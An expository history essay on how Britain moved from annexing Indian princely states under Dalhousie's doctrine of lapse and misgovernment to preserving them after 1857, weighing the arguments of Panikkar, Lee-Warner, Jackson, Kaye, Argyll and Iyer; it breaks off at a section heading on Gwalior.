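# Britain's shift from annexing Indian princely states to preserving them after 1857

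## Princes, treaties and British supremacy before 1857

The princely states were the parts of India that hereditary rulers continued to govern. British officials called them "native states" and kept them separate from British India, the provinces under direct British administration. Between 1848 and 1856 the East India Company, a London trading corporation that had become the ruling power in India, annexed one state after another, ending their separate existence and absorbing them into British India. The rebellion of 1857 destroyed British authority across much of the north for some months. In 1858 the British Crown took over the Company's government and renounced further annexation, and it kept several hundred princes on their thrones until 1947. These princes had long since lost the power to make war or alliances independently, through a kind of treaty that the Company began developing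 in the 1760s.

### What counted as a state

In *The Native States of India* (1910), Sir William Lee-Warner, a senior British official, defined a state as a community with a fixed territory whose ruler exercised, in his own right and with British recognition, any of the powers of internal government. A ruler therefore needed only one such power for his territory to qualify. Lee-Warner held that sovereignty is divisible, so a prince could tax and judge his subjects while the British alone decided on war, peace and treaties.

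The usual count of 562 princely states comes from the Indian States Committee (1929), a three-man inquiry for the British government. By its figures, the states covered 598,138 square miles and had 68.7 million people, or about two-fifths of the land and one-fifth of the population of India without Burma. The 108 states in the committee's top class held 86 per cent of the states' area, and Hyderabad alone had 12.5 million people. The bottom class consisted of 327 estates and other holdings, some of only a few acres.

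Other counts differ because their compilers defined a state differently. The *Imperial Gazetteer of India* reached 693 by including Nepal and the Shan states of Burma, though Lee-Warner objected to including either. *Princely States*, an encyclopedia survey, counts fewer than a hundred states with real powers to collect taxes and dispense justice. Some of the small states owed their status to British record-keeping. Baroda, a large state in western India, had tribute-payers in the Mahi Kanta district, and in 1820 the British took over their management. According to Lee-Warner, everyone on the tribute lists became a state, while neighbours of similar standing who stayed under Baroda did not.

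The larger states had varied origins. Some of the Rajput houses of the north-west were older than the Mughal empire, which had dominated India since the sixteenth century. Hyderabad and Awadh were Mughal provinces whose governors made themselves independent as the empire declined. Gwalior, Indore and Baroda belonged to generals of the Marathas, a Hindu power that spread from western India under a chief minister, the Peshwa, at Poona. Only forty states ever had treaties with the British. The others had a lesser agreement or a sanad (a written grant from a superior), or had simply gained recognition over time.

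### How a subsidiary alliance worked

The Company's system of alliances began with a border problem. In 1764 its troops defeated the ruler of Awadh, up the Ganges from the Company's territory in Bengal. Annexing Awadh would have given the Company a long land frontier to defend against the Marathas and the Afghans, so it made the ruler an ally instead. It promised to defend his territory, and he promised to pay for the troops. Panikkar (1929), in *The Evolution of British Policy Towards Indian States, 1774-1858*, traces how this bargain developed, clause by clause, into the subsidiary alliance, a treaty by which a ruler paid for British-commanded troops and gave up his own foreign policy in return for protection. Panikkar was an Indian historian who also worked for the Chamber of Princes, the rulers' own assembly, and he reads the treaties with the princes' rights in mind.

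The alliance took its full form at Hyderabad in 1798. Three years earlier, the Marathas had crushed the army of the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, while the Company stayed neutral. The Nizam then turned to French officers to rebuild his forces. Lord Wellesley, the new Governor-General, wanted to remove the French and gain the Nizam's support for a war against Mysore, the strongest Muslim power in the south.

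The Nizam first disbanded the French-led corps and accepted six battalions under British officers, stationed permanently in his territory. The alliance had no end date, so he could no longer choose his allies.

The ruler also had to pay for the battalions. Panikkar puts the usual subsidy at about a third of a state's revenue, due every year even though revenue rose and fell with the monsoon. When rulers fell into arrears, the Company took land in place of cash. In Hyderabad it gave up a claim to 4 million rupees a year and received full sovereignty over districts rated at 6.2 million. Lee-Warner treats the land as security and blames the princes, who he says seldom paid punctually or in good faith. Panikkar thinks the Company knew from the start that such sums could not be paid regularly. The Hyderabad figures tend to support Panikkar, although the districts' rated value may differ from the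 revenue the Company collected.

The Nizam also agreed to deal with other powers only through the Company. The Peshwa signed a similar treaty at Bassein in 1802, agreeing to let the Company arbitrate his disputes with Hyderabad and Baroda, to consult it before negotiating with anyone else, and to dismiss from his service the subjects of any European nation at war with Britain.

The British also posted a political officer, the Resident, at a prince's court. Residents began as envoys. Lord Cornwallis, Governor-General from 1786, asked only that princes regard them as representing a government "at least equal in power and dignity to their own". At Hyderabad this restraint lasted until 1804, about six years after the treaty. The Nizam's chief minister died that year, and the Resident pressed the Nizam to appoint Mir Alam, a known friend of the British. When a faction at court resisted, Mir Alam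 took shelter in the Resident's house, and the Resident made the Nizam dismiss the faction's leaders. A later Resident objected when the Nizam asked one of his own ministers for accounts, because he considered this "undue interference" in the minister's duties.

The protection was still worth having. Eighteenth-century rulers lost their thrones to neighbours, rival heirs and their own generals. In Mysore, the general Haidar Ali had pushed aside the Hindu dynasty he served. Wellesley overthrew Haidar's son Tipu in 1799 and restored the old family as a protected ally, paying the largest subsidy of any state. A prince with Company battalions at his capital did not need to fear losing his throne to such rivals, but the battalions took their orders from the British and he could not send them away. Wellesley openly stated in a dispatch of 1804 that the aim was to make the states too dependent to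 attempt anything dangerous to the British empire.

Lee-Warner concedes in *The Native States of India* that a prince's subjects lived under "the continual pressure of a force" able to crush a revolt against misrule. Sir Charles Metcalfe, Resident at Hyderabad in the early 1820s, argued that if the British protected the Nizam against rebellion, they owed his people some protection from him. The argument is strong, but it was dangerous for the prince because it made the British guarantee of his throne a reason to supervise him.

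### From near-equals to subordinates

The early treaties read like agreements between equals. When Robert Clive made terms with the Nawab of Bengal in 1757, the Nawab swore by God and his prophet, and Clive by God and "our Saviour". In the league of 1790 against Mysore, the Company, the Nizam and the Peshwa agreed to make peace only by mutual consent. As late as 1800 the Company declared that the Nizam had absolute authority over his children, relations, subjects and servants, and that it had "no manner of concern" with them.

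Panikkar argues that such promises were more than politeness. Wellesley found them a nuisance and left them out in Mysore, where conquest let him dictate terms, so where they do appear, he must have been unable to get the terms he wanted. This inference is sound for the signing of the treaties but is a weaker guide to the years that followed, because the affair of Mir Alam came only four years after the Company had disclaimed all concern with the Nizam's servants.

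Lee-Warner argues that the British did not intend to subordinate every Indian state, because their wars were defensive and necessity forced the Company to expand against its wishes. Panikkar disagrees, citing an 1803 memorandum by Sir George Barlow, the senior member of Wellesley's council, who thought it absolutely necessary that no Indian state should survive except under British support or control. Each is partly right. Officials in India wanted supremacy, but the Company's treasury was empty and its directors in London did not want to pay for it. They recalled Wellesley in 1805. Barlow himself, as acting Governor-General, then had to give up alliances, and for some years the British turned away princes who asked for protection, including the rulers of Bikaner and Bhopal.

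That retreat left much of central India to warring chiefs and to the Pindaris, bands of mounted plunderers who raided into British territory. Lord Hastings, Governor-General from 1813 to 1823, went to war with them, broke up what remained of the Maratha confederacy and annexed most of the Peshwa's lands. In 1817 and 1818 he signed treaties with most of the Rajput states. These differed from Wellesley's in one phrase, the ruler's promise of "subordinate co-operation". The ruler still had absolute power within his state, and British law did not apply there. Panikkar points out that the phrase could be stretched without limit, and later governments read it as a promise to follow whatever advice they gave. Lee-Warner calls the policy "subordinate isolation" because each state was tied to the British and cut off from the others.

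Hastings wanted a narrower form of supremacy. He wrote in his private journal that he wished to hold the states as vassals "in substance, though not in name". They would be fully sovereign at home but owe Britain two duties: to bring their forces when called, and to submit their disputes to British judgment. He rejected Metcalfe's case for intervening in Hyderabad, replying that Britain's greater strength gave it no general right over an ally, because by that reasoning "a powerful State should never want a colour for subjugating a weak neighbour".

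His successors came to claim the general right anyway. Britain's claimed supremacy over all the princely states, whatever each state's treaty contained, was called paramountcy, and Britain was called the paramount power. The claim rested partly on treaties and sanads, but also on past decisions and on usage, meaning whatever the British had done before without effective protest. Lee-Warner ranked usage above the written text where the two conflicted. He also held that a principle laid down in a treaty with one state could bind the rest. For instance, he treated the reason the British gave for limiting the size of Gwalior's army in 1844 as a rule for every prince.

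Nobody set the limits of this supremacy, and Lee-Warner thought them "wisely left undefined". This favoured the British, since a prince could never prove that a demand exceeded those limits. *The Relations of the Government of India with the Indian States, 1858-1918*, a later history, calls the position in 1858 "full of ambiguities" and criticises writers on the subject for confusing treaty rights with moral claims. In the 1920s, princes and officials were still arguing about how far paramountcy extended.

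### Who made the decisions

Before 1858 the Governor-General and his council in Calcutta made policy towards the princes and answered to two bodies in London. The Court of Directors, elected by the Company's shareholders, ran the Company and could recall the Governor-General. The Board of Control, made up of ministers and privy councillors and set up by Parliament in 1784, supervised the directors and could alter their dispatches and send secret orders on war and diplomacy. In the 1784 Act, Parliament also declared schemes of conquest repugnant to the nation's honour. It barred the Governor-General from starting a war, or from guaranteeing a prince's territory by treaty, without orders from London, unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to attack the Company or a protected ally. But letters took months each way, so a determined Governor-General could fight a war before London could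 stop him, as Wellesley did repeatedly before his recall.

The rebellion that ended this arrangement began in May 1857, when Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut, marched to Delhi and proclaimed the aged Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, their sovereign. The trigger was a new rifle cartridge that the men believed was greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. They were already aggrieved over pay and service, afraid for their religion, and angry at the 1856 annexation of Awadh, where many of them had their homes. The revolt spread through the Ganges plain and central India, drawing in landholders, peasants and some dispossessed ruling families. The armies of Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and most princes sided with the British or stayed out of the revolt. British and Indian troops retook Delhi in September 1857 and Lucknow, the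 capital of Awadh, the following March. They broke the main resistance in central India by the middle of 1858, though fighting continued in places into 1859.

In August 1858 Parliament passed an Act ending the Company's rule. A Secretary of State for India, a cabinet minister with an advisory council, replaced the directors and the Board of Control. The Governor-General stayed on and took a second title, Viceroy, as the Crown's representative. The Act also made the Company's treaties binding on the Queen, so the princes did not have to renegotiate them. The Indian States Committee took the view that the Act changed the administrative arrangements for using the Crown's powers over the states but did not add to those powers.

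### Adoption and the question of heirs

Treaties usually bound a ruler and his heirs and successors, so it mattered who counted as an heir. Hindu law allows a man without a son to adopt one, often from among his own kin. The boy's parents give him up in a formal ceremony. He then inherits from his adoptive father instead of his birth family, and performs the funeral rites and later offerings on which, in Hindu belief, the father's welfare after death depends. In many regions, a widow could adopt on behalf of a husband who had died without a son. Some schools of law required that he had given permission while alive, but the school followed in the Maratha country gave widows more freedom to adopt.

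Ruling families adopted often, because many princes left no surviving son. The British accepted that an adopted son inherited a prince's private property and performed his rites, but disputed whether he also inherited the throne if the paramount power had not agreed to the adoption. Lord Dalhousie, Governor-General from 1848 to 1856, held that the throne did not pass without that agreement, and he justified several of his annexations on this ground. The problem arose mainly in Hindu houses, because Muslim law gives an adopted child no comparable right to inherit.

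## Lapse and misgovernment as grounds for annexation

Dalhousie set out his doctrine in a minute, or signed official opinion, of 30 August 1848, about eight months after he reached India. The doctrine predated him. In 1834 the Company's directors had told their officials to treat permission to adopt an heir to a throne as "the exception, not the rule", and the British had refused adoptions and annexed the small states of Colaba in 1841 and Mandvi in 1843. Dalhousie applied the doctrine more often and to larger states. Much of the early writing about his annexations dates from the 1860s, when critics were blaming them for the rebellion and his friends were defending him, so most of it takes a side.

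### Satara and the minute of 1848

The minute concerned Satara, a small state in the Maratha country that the British had created. The Peshwa had kept a descendant of Shivaji, the founder of Maratha power, as a prisoner. After defeating the Peshwa, Lord Hastings gave this descendant part of the Peshwa's lands in 1819, hoping to reconcile the Marathas to British rule. The treaty granted the territory in perpetual sovereignty to the Raja, "his heirs and successors", but barred him from dealing with other courts, even over a marriage, except through the Resident. In 1839 the British deposed him for intrigue and enthroned his brother, who governed well but had no son. On 5 April 1848, a few hours before he died, the brother adopted a boy.

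Dalhousie's argument for annexation applied to states he considered dependent on the British, including Satara. In such a state, he argued, an adopted son needed British consent to inherit the throne, though not the private property. He held that the British were free to refuse consent and normally should, because the people would be better off under British rule. He allowed exceptions for "some strong political reason", and he thought the British should drop any claim open to "even a shadow of doubt".

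Satara was plainly dependent, but Hastings could have limited the succession to sons by birth when he made the grant, and did not. Officials knew that such wording mattered. Wellesley struck the words "heirs and successors" from the draft of the 1799 Mysore treaty as "unnecessary and dangerous". *Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, a chapter of a general history from the late 1860s, cites this as proof that the Mysore grant was for one ruler's lifetime. If it was, the same words in the Satara treaty must have given that family more than a lifetime grant.

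Sir George Clerk, the Governor of Bombay, wanted to recognise the boy but agreed that custom required the paramount power's consent before an adopted son could take a throne. The evidence for this custom was weaker than his agreement suggests. Jackson's *Vindication of the Marquis of Dalhousie's Indian Administration* (1865) relies on an 1847 survey in which the Residents at Indian courts confirmed the rule almost without exception. But their answers concerned an adopted son's right to revenue grants and privileges that came from his ruler. They showed how princes treated their own landholders, which does not prove how an overlord should treat princes.

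There was also a religious objection. John Kaye, an India Office official and historian who became Dalhousie's best-known critic, wrote that Hindus dreaded lapse because it pursued a man "beyond the grave". Jackson replies that Dalhousie never questioned the spiritual effect of an adoption, and Jackson is right about the funeral rites. Later, at Jhansi, Dalhousie even stopped a British official from giving a dead Raja's property to the widow, because it legally belonged to the adopted son.

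Clerk and Dalhousie disagreed over whether the British could refuse consent to an adoption. Clerk argued that an adopted son was an heir under Hindu law, so a treaty with the Raja's heirs obliged the British to consent. J. P. Willoughby, a member of Clerk's council, answered that the treaty gave the Raja no right to create an heir. He thought that when a state fell to the British fairly, they should revive it only in special circumstances. Jackson adds that requiring permission means nothing if it can't be refused. This is hard to refute, but princes had to judge by what the British usually did. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) counts fifteen rulers who died without natural heirs between 1835 and 1847, and the British annexed only one of their states.

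The Raja of Satara had sought the government's consent to an adoption. Jackson, who defends Dalhousie, writes that the application came too late to reach the government, since the Raja sealed it two days before his death. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, another defence, says that the Raja had asked repeatedly and that the Resident had replied that he had no power to agree. Argyll, also defending Dalhousie, reports in *India under Dalhousie and Canning* (1865) that Clerk himself had ordered the Resident not to recognise any adoption. The government was therefore partly responsible for the lack of consent on which it based its claim.

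It was also hard to argue that Satara's people would benefit from British rule. Dalhousie admitted that they had lately enjoyed a "just and mild" government, and his only objection was that nobody knew how the adopted boy would turn out. His other reasons were practical. Annexation would close a gap between the army stations at Poona and Belgaum, raise revenue and make administration uniform. The directors approved it on 24 January 1849, despite protests from a minority. They ruled that an adopted heir could not succeed to a dependent state without British consent, and that they had made no pledge to give it.

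### Jhansi and Nagpur

Two more rulers died within weeks of each other at the end of 1853. One was Gangadhar Rao, Raja of Jhansi, a small state in Bundelkhand in central India. Jhansi had once been a governorship under the Peshwa. The British took over the Peshwa's rights in 1817 and made the governor's family hereditary rulers by treaty. Gangadhar Rao adopted a five-year-old cousin the day before he died, and his widow, Lakshmibai, claimed the throne for the boy.

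Dalhousie relied on a distinction Sir Charles Metcalfe had drawn in 1837 between sovereign princes and chiefs who held land by grant from a sovereign. Metcalfe thought that Hindu sovereign princes could adopt heirs and that the British had to recognise any regular adoption, but that whoever had granted land to a chief could limit the succession to sons by birth. Dalhousie classed Jhansi as such a grant because its rulers had been the Peshwa's officers. Colonel John Low, the member of his council most opposed to annexation, agreed that they "were never sovereigns".

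Argyll cites a precedent from Jhansi itself. In 1835 an earlier Raja also adopted a boy the day before his death, and the British set the boy aside in favour of an uncle. But the state stayed in the same family, so the case showed that the British could choose between claimants, not that they could abolish the throne. By 1853 no male descendant of any earlier ruler survived, so the British would have had to choose the adopted boy or an outsider. Dalhousie admitted that Jhansi would bring little material gain, but argued that it lay among British districts and that its own rulers had governed badly, letting the revenue fall from 1.8 million rupees to 300,000.

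Nagpur was far larger. Dalhousie put it at 80,000 square miles, with over 4 million people and a revenue of 4 million rupees. After its ruler attacked the British in 1817, Hastings replaced him with a boy from the same family, Raghuji Bhonsla. Raghuji died in December 1853 with no biological or adopted son. Dalhousie saw the question as whether the British should give the throne away "a second time".

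Low opposed annexing Nagpur. He argued that the treaty did not limit the succession to sons by birth and that Raghuji had been loyal. Since Maratha custom allowed Raghuji's widow to adopt, Low thought the government should have invited the family to propose a successor instead of hurrying to end the state. Dalhousie annexed Nagpur without waiting for London. The widow later adopted a boy, and the family sent agents to England without success. An earlier adoption would probably have made no difference. Jackson calls it "mere conjecture" that Dalhousie would have refused consent if a prince had asked in time, but Dalhousie wrote in his Nagpur minute that the government would have had a duty to reject an adoption there.

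The case for British rule was stronger at Nagpur than at Satara. A British Resident had governed Nagpur while Raghuji was a child, and several later Residents reported that cultivators and traders wanted British rule back. One of them, Charles Mansel, preferred to keep an Indian government but reported that the Raja drank heavily and let his favourites sell justice. These witnesses were all British, but they gave similar accounts of public opinion even though they disagreed about annexation.

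Low conceded that the British might govern better, but he objected that people everywhere prefer their own customs, that Indians of rank could not rise under British rule, and that every prince would feel less secure. Jackson answered that if a preference for Indian rulers counted, the British would have to leave India. His answer was candid, but it did not address Low's warning about the princes.

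Dalhousie declared that only the people's welfare would have moved him to propose annexing Nagpur. In the same minute, he described how its cotton would make English manufacturers less dependent on a foreign supplier and how its territory would join several British provinces together. The government then auctioned the royal jewels, furniture and elephants. It kept the proceeds, about 2 million rupees, as a fund for the family, but even *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* concedes that the sale revolted Indian opinion.

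The other states that lapsed were small. Sambalpur, a sparsely populated forest state south-west of Bengal, lapsed in 1849 when its ruler died without a son or an adopted heir. Iyer also lists Jaitpur, Baghat and Udaipur (a minor state in central India, not the great Rajput state of the same name). These lapses are usually dated to 1849, 1850 and 1852 respectively. Lord Canning, who succeeded Dalhousie in 1856, reversed the annexations of Baghat and Udaipur.

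In the 1850s the British also ended the titles and pensions of the Nawab of the Carnatic and the Raja of Tanjore, whose families had lost their territory under Wellesley. The Nawab was a Muslim, and Dalhousie's defenders stressed that lapse could not apply to Muslim princes. The British refused to let the Nawab's uncle succeed him on a different legal ground, that the treaty of 1801 had been a personal settlement with an earlier Nawab.

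### Karauli and the meaning of "dependent"

In July 1852 the Raja of Karauli, a small Rajput state, died after adopting a boy named Bharat Pal without British permission. Low, then the Governor-General's agent in the Rajput country, wanted to recognise the boy at once. Dalhousie thought the arguments favoured lapse, because Karauli had accepted British supremacy by treaty and British officers had run its government for many years. But he also saw that annexation might alarm the older Rajput houses, so he referred the question to London.

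The directors refused in January 1853. They wrote that Satara was entirely a British gift, while Karauli was much older than British power in India and was only a "protected ally". They judged dependence by where a state's title came from, whereas Dalhousie thought a ruler's submission could be enough. By his test, every Rajput state that had promised "subordinate co-operation" might be legally open to lapse, although he wrote that the government would not wish to disturb the old ones.

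The directors' own test was also hard to apply. The Bhonslas had ruled Nagpur before the British defeated them, and one former Resident held that Nagpur had exactly the same status as Gwalior, which nobody proposed to treat as a British creation. To call Nagpur a gift, the directors had to count returning a conquered throne to the same family as creating a new state.

Karauli survived under a different heir. While London deliberated, an older kinsman, Madan Pal, claimed the throne with the support of the chiefs and the royal women. Sir Henry Lawrence, who had replaced Low, found that Bharat Pal's adoption had been irregular, and Dalhousie recognised Madan Pal. Jackson therefore thinks the delay was fortunate, whereas Kaye argued that it had convinced the Rajput princes that the British meant to absorb them all. Jackson reasonably objects that Kaye gave neither a date nor a place for rumours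 to that effect.

Jackson is less convincing when he claims that "ten minutes' conversation" with a Resident would have reassured any independent prince. The Governor-General and the directors had just disagreed about which states were dependent, so a Resident could not have settled the matter. Every printed copy of the Satara minute also referred to the disposal of "independent" states. Jackson believes this was a misprint for "dependent", and the minute's argument supports him, but a worried prince could hardly have known that.

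### Did the lapsed states gain from British rule?

Iyer's study can be used to test Dalhousie's claim about the people's welfare. The British tended to take better farmland, so a simple comparison of British and princely districts would confuse the effects of British rule with those of the land. To separate the two, Iyer uses the deaths of rulers without natural heirs between 1848 and 1856, which were largely a matter of chance.

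Her sample consists of states that the British had not annexed before 1848. In eight of them, covering 20 modern districts, a ruler died without a natural heir. The British permanently annexed four of these states, Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur, which cover 16 of the 20 districts. In the other 65 states, they annexed 18 of 161 districts. They thus annexed 80 per cent of the districts where a ruler died without a natural heir, against about 11 per cent elsewhere.

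Iyer finds that direct British rule left districts with fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence, and with no significant advantage in farming. In a simpler comparison that adjusts for geography, the share of villages with a middle school was 8.5 percentage points lower in districts annexed by lapse than in former princely districts, and the share with a road was 11.3 points lower. These figures average data from 1981 and 1991.

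The result rests on only eight deaths, and Nagpur was much bigger than the other lapsed states. It also concerns conditions more than a century later, so it cannot show whether the people of Nagpur were better off in 1860 than under Raghuji. But it is evidence against the assumption that British administration would bring lasting benefits that a princely government could not.

### Awadh and the charge of misgovernment

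The British could annex a state by lapse only when its ruler died and the heir was disputed, but they could annex one for misgovernment whenever they judged its ruler unfit. A state's age, religion or number of princes therefore gave it no protection against a charge of misgovernment. The British annexed Awadh on this ground in 1856.

The British had helped to create the misgovernment in Awadh. Under a treaty of 1801, its ruler gave up a large part of his territory instead of paying the Company a subsidy, and the Company promised to defend him against "all foreign and domestic enemies". He promised to govern well through his own officers and to follow British advice. Jackson, who is defending Dalhousie, still thinks nobody could have devised a system more certain to fail. The ruler did not need to fear his subjects, but he depended on British troops to enforce his orders, and anyone with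 the Resident's favour could ignore him.

In 1837 Lord Auckland, then Governor-General, negotiated a treaty with a milder remedy. If misrule became severe, British officers could run the affected districts for as long as necessary, pay the surplus revenue to the King and eventually hand the districts back. The directors rejected the treaty, but Auckland told the King only that he no longer had to pay for the extra troops it required. The government printed the treaty in an official collection in 1845. Lord Hardinge, the Governor-General before Dalhousie, cited it in 1847 when he gave the King two years to reform, and the Resident, Colonel William Sleeman, was still relying on it in 1851. The kings therefore had good reason to think they risked only a temporary loss of control.

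The evidence of misrule was serious. Colonel James Outram, sent to Lucknow as Resident in 1854, reported that more than 2,000 people were killed each year and that, over seven years, an average of 78 villages a year were burnt or plundered. His figures came from the British side, and the government had asked for his report to decide what to do. But he and Sleeman both generally favoured keeping Indian states, which makes their accounts harder to dismiss.

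In June 1855 Dalhousie considered four courses for Awadh. The King could give up his powers and let the British annex the state, keep his title while the Company governed permanently, hand over the administration for a limited time, or let the Resident direct his officers. Dalhousie recommended the second. He advised against formal annexation because the kings had always been loyal, and against the last two courses because he thought temporary or divided rule had failed in Hyderabad, the Punjab and Nagpur. Mysore was an obvious counter-example, because the British had governed it since 1831 while the Raja kept his title, and Dalhousie himself praised the results.

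Dalhousie also wanted the King's consent. If the King refused, the British would cancel the treaty of 1801 and withdraw their troops. Dalhousie expected a revolt to force the King to accept terms within a month. His council thought this too indirect and wanted to take over whether or not the King agreed. The Cabinet in London, which included Argyll, took a similar view. In November 1855 the directors authorised Dalhousie to assume the government by force if necessary.

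Early in 1856 Outram offered the King, Wajid Ali Shah, a treaty that would leave him his title and a guaranteed income. The King placed his turban in Outram's hands and refused to sign. Three days later the British proclaimed that the government of Awadh belonged to the Company for ever.

The legal case against a temporary takeover was that the directors had annulled the treaty of 1837 and that the treaty of 1801 required reform through the King's own officers. In private instructions to Outram, Dalhousie admitted that the failure to tell the King about the annulment was "embarrassing". It would have been fairer to offer the King the terms that the British had let him believe were still in force. The treaty of 1801 did not prevent the British from proposing those terms again, but Dalhousie had decided that they would not work.

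The two courses also differed in who would receive the revenue. Sir Henry Lawrence thought the British should take over Awadh's government but that "not a rupee" should reach the Company. Argyll ridiculed the idea of paying the surplus to a king whom the British had just declared unfit to rule, and said it should benefit the people. On its own, that argument is persuasive, but he also thought the Government of India was entitled to a share. This gave the government a financial interest in finding against the princes whose conduct it judged.

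### The quarrel over Dalhousie

Critics in the 1860s attacked Dalhousie fiercely. Jackson quotes Major Evans Bell, a former officer in India, who called him "the very worst and basest of rulers". He also quotes Edwin Arnold, a biographer, who likened the story of Dalhousie's annexations to brigands counting their spoil. Kaye accused Dalhousie of "special pleading". Jackson replied that the states had lapsed by operation of law and that Dalhousie "merely happened to be the governor" at the time.

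Jackson accepts, however, that the real question was whether Dalhousie should have waived his legal rights. This brings him closer to the critics than his tone suggests, since Clerk and Low had also accepted parts of the legal case. Dalhousie believed that the government was bound to take whatever was justly its due. But the right to refuse consent to an adoption also allowed the government to grant it, as the directors had done for the chief of Sangli to reward his loyalty. Jackson's better reply is to ask why critics who thought the annexations unjust did not demand that Britain return the territory.

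On Awadh, the documents support the claim by Dalhousie's defenders that he recommended less than his superiors ordered. Argyll emphasizes this, but he also describes leaving a king with an empty title as annexation "without the avowal of the name". If he is right, Dalhousie's preferred plan was itself close to annexation and was more moderate mainly in form.

### Did annexation cause the rebellion?

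Awadh provides the best evidence that it did. Many sepoys, the Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army, had homes there. They had been able to take complaints about their land to the British Resident, who pressed them on the King's officials, but they lost this privilege when the British took over the government. The first British land settlement also took villages from many talukdars, great landholders who often had forts and armed followers. The British would later seek their support. After the troops at Lucknow mutinied, much of the countryside joined them.

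Anger at the loss of a king is hard to separate from anger at the loss of land. In *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, Mukherjee credits the historian Eric Stokes with relating rural revolt to land revenue, transfers of land, patterns of landholding and the leadership of local magnates. These pressures also existed in districts that had been under British rule for half a century, including the country around Meerut and Delhi, where the rebellion began. Dalhousie's annexations cannot directly explain the revolt there.

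Besides the cartridges, soldiers resented an 1856 order requiring new recruits to accept service overseas, which many high-caste Hindus feared would make them lose their caste. Iyer notes that the historian Saul David treats the outbreak as a mutiny by soldiers who wanted better pay and careers. Such grievances explain why the rebellion started in the regiments, but not why civilians joined it in some districts and stayed out in others.

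Two of the lapsed states, Jhansi and Sambalpur, rose, while the other two, Satara and Nagpur, stayed mostly quiet, although officials uncovered plots in both. Jackson argues that if annexation had been the cause, states with the same grievance would have behaved alike. But Bengal troops mutinied at Jhansi, while Satara and Nagpur lay within reach of the largely loyal Bombay and Madras armies. A local grievance may have led to revolt only where British authority had already collapsed.

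The mutineers at Jhansi killed the Europeans there, and Lakshmibai took over the government. She later died fighting the British. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* holds her responsible for the killings, a charge later historians have disputed. Jackson doubts that a boy Raja could have controlled Jhansi when the rulers of Gwalior and Indore could barely manage their own troops. He is probably right that recognising the boy would not have prevented the mutiny, but it would have given Lakshmibai a throne to protect by siding with the British.

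The Punjab is the usual counter-example, showing that recent annexation did not always lead to revolt. Dalhousie annexed it in 1849 after the second of two wars against the Sikhs, and Argyll points out that men who had fought the British there helped them attack Delhi in 1857. It is weaker evidence about lapse, because the Punjab had fallen in war. Low had told the council in 1854 that Indians generally understood conquest, but could not see what crime a loyal state had committed by lacking an heir.

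Nana Sahib, who led the revolt at Cawnpore, had a personal grievance against Dalhousie, but he was not one of the rulers whom Dalhousie dispossessed, and his case did not involve lapse. He was the adopted son of the last Peshwa, who had surrendered his territory in 1818 for a pension of 800,000 rupees a year. When the Peshwa died in 1851, the British let Nana Sahib keep an estate and at least 2.8 million rupees of inherited property, but they stopped the pension. Jackson argues that they would have stopped it even for a son by birth, because it was granted only for the Peshwa's lifetime. The Peshwa's repeated requests that the government provide for his family after his death support this reading.

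Fear of future annexation is an even weaker explanation for the rebellion of 1857. The princes who still had their thrones had the most to fear, yet few of them rebelled.

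## Loyalty in 1857 and the breakwater argument

In July 1858, while fighting continued in Awadh and central India, Lord Stanley, the minister responsible for India, asked Canning for a list of the princes who had distinguished themselves by "acts of fidelity and friendship", so that the government could reward them. Bell quotes the request in *A Letter to H. M. Durand, Esq*, a pamphlet from the 1880s. Stanley expected to find the rulers of Gwalior, Indore, Hyderabad and Nepal high on the list, though their conduct had varied widely. Nepal, an independent kingdom, had sent an army to help retake Lucknow. Hyderabad's government had mainly kept its own people quiet. The ruler of Gwalior had lost his capital to the rebels and needed the British to recover it, and British officers could not agree whether the ruler of Indore had helped them or attacked them.

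### What the loyal princes did

The most active help came from the Sikh states south-east of the Sutlej river, near the road from the Punjab to Delhi. According to Aitchison's *Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, the government's official compilation, the Raja of Jind was the first man to march against the mutineers at Delhi. His troops formed the vanguard of the British army, he stayed in camp until the city fell, and some of his men joined the assault. Patiala was the largest of these states, and its Maharaja sent a force that kept the Grand Trunk Road open behind the army. He also lent the British money and sent troops to Gwalior and Dholpur.

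These rulers had practical reasons to help. The British had protected them from the Sikh kingdom of Lahore since 1809, and in return could call on them for service in war. The rulers had also seen the British punish the Raja of Nabha for withholding supplies when war with Lahore broke out in 1845. The British deposed him, confiscated about a quarter of his territory and gave some of it to Patiala and Faridkot. His son sided with the British in 1857.

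Rewa, a Rajput state south of the Ganges, stayed with the British, and its troops helped to clear and hold the road between Mirzapur, on the Ganges, and Jabalpur. The rebels had hoped the Raja would join them. In April 1857, before the outbreak at Meerut, the British caught a sepoy carrying a treasonable message to his court. *Durand and Holkar*, a chapter of a Victorian history of the rebellion, treats the incident as one of several attempts to sound out the princes.

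The Nawab of Rampur was more exposed. His small state lay in Rohilkhand, where a rebel government held power at Bareilly for about a year. He could do little fighting there, but he sent money, supplies and intelligence to the Europeans who had fled to the hills at Naini Tal, and he managed the neighbouring district of Moradabad for the British.

In Bhopal the ruler and the soldiers behaved differently. Sikandar Begum governed the state for her young daughter. The state's main force was a contingent, a body of Indian soldiers that the state paid for and British officers commanded. In May 1857 Colonel Henry Durand, the acting British agent at Indore, called part of the Bhopal Contingent to his Residency because he thought these men were the least likely to waver. By Durand's own account, only fourteen gunners would fight when the Residency was attacked on 1 July. The Begum nevertheless protected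 the British officers in her territory until they could leave, and about 800 men from Bhopal joined the British campaign in central India in January 1858.

Hyderabad helped the British most by staying out of the revolt. A new Nizam took the throne in May 1857, and his chief minister, Salar Jung, ran the government. Salar Jung warned the Resident of trouble before a crowd attacked the Residency in July, and he kept the state from joining the rebellion. The Chamber of Princes' *The British Crown & the Indian States*, a statement of the princes' case from the late 1920s, credits his policy with helping to save the empire. The Chamber had an interest in saying so, but many British officials agreed.

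At the time, however, they could not rely on Hyderabad. In June 1857 a column from Bombay was marching to Mhow, the British station near Indore, where the native troops were close to mutiny. It turned aside to suppress disturbances at Aurangabad, in the Nizam's territory, because officials feared that the rest of his troops would follow. The column then halted there, so Durand lost the reinforcements he had been counting on, and a loyal state tied down British soldiers who were badly needed elsewhere.

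By 1858 Hyderabad was contributing soldiers. The Hyderabad Contingent fought through central India under Sir Hugh Rose. When its men heard on their way home that Gwalior had fallen, they asked to turn back and fight again. But they served under British officers, so their keenness is weak evidence of what the Nizam wanted.

### Gwalior

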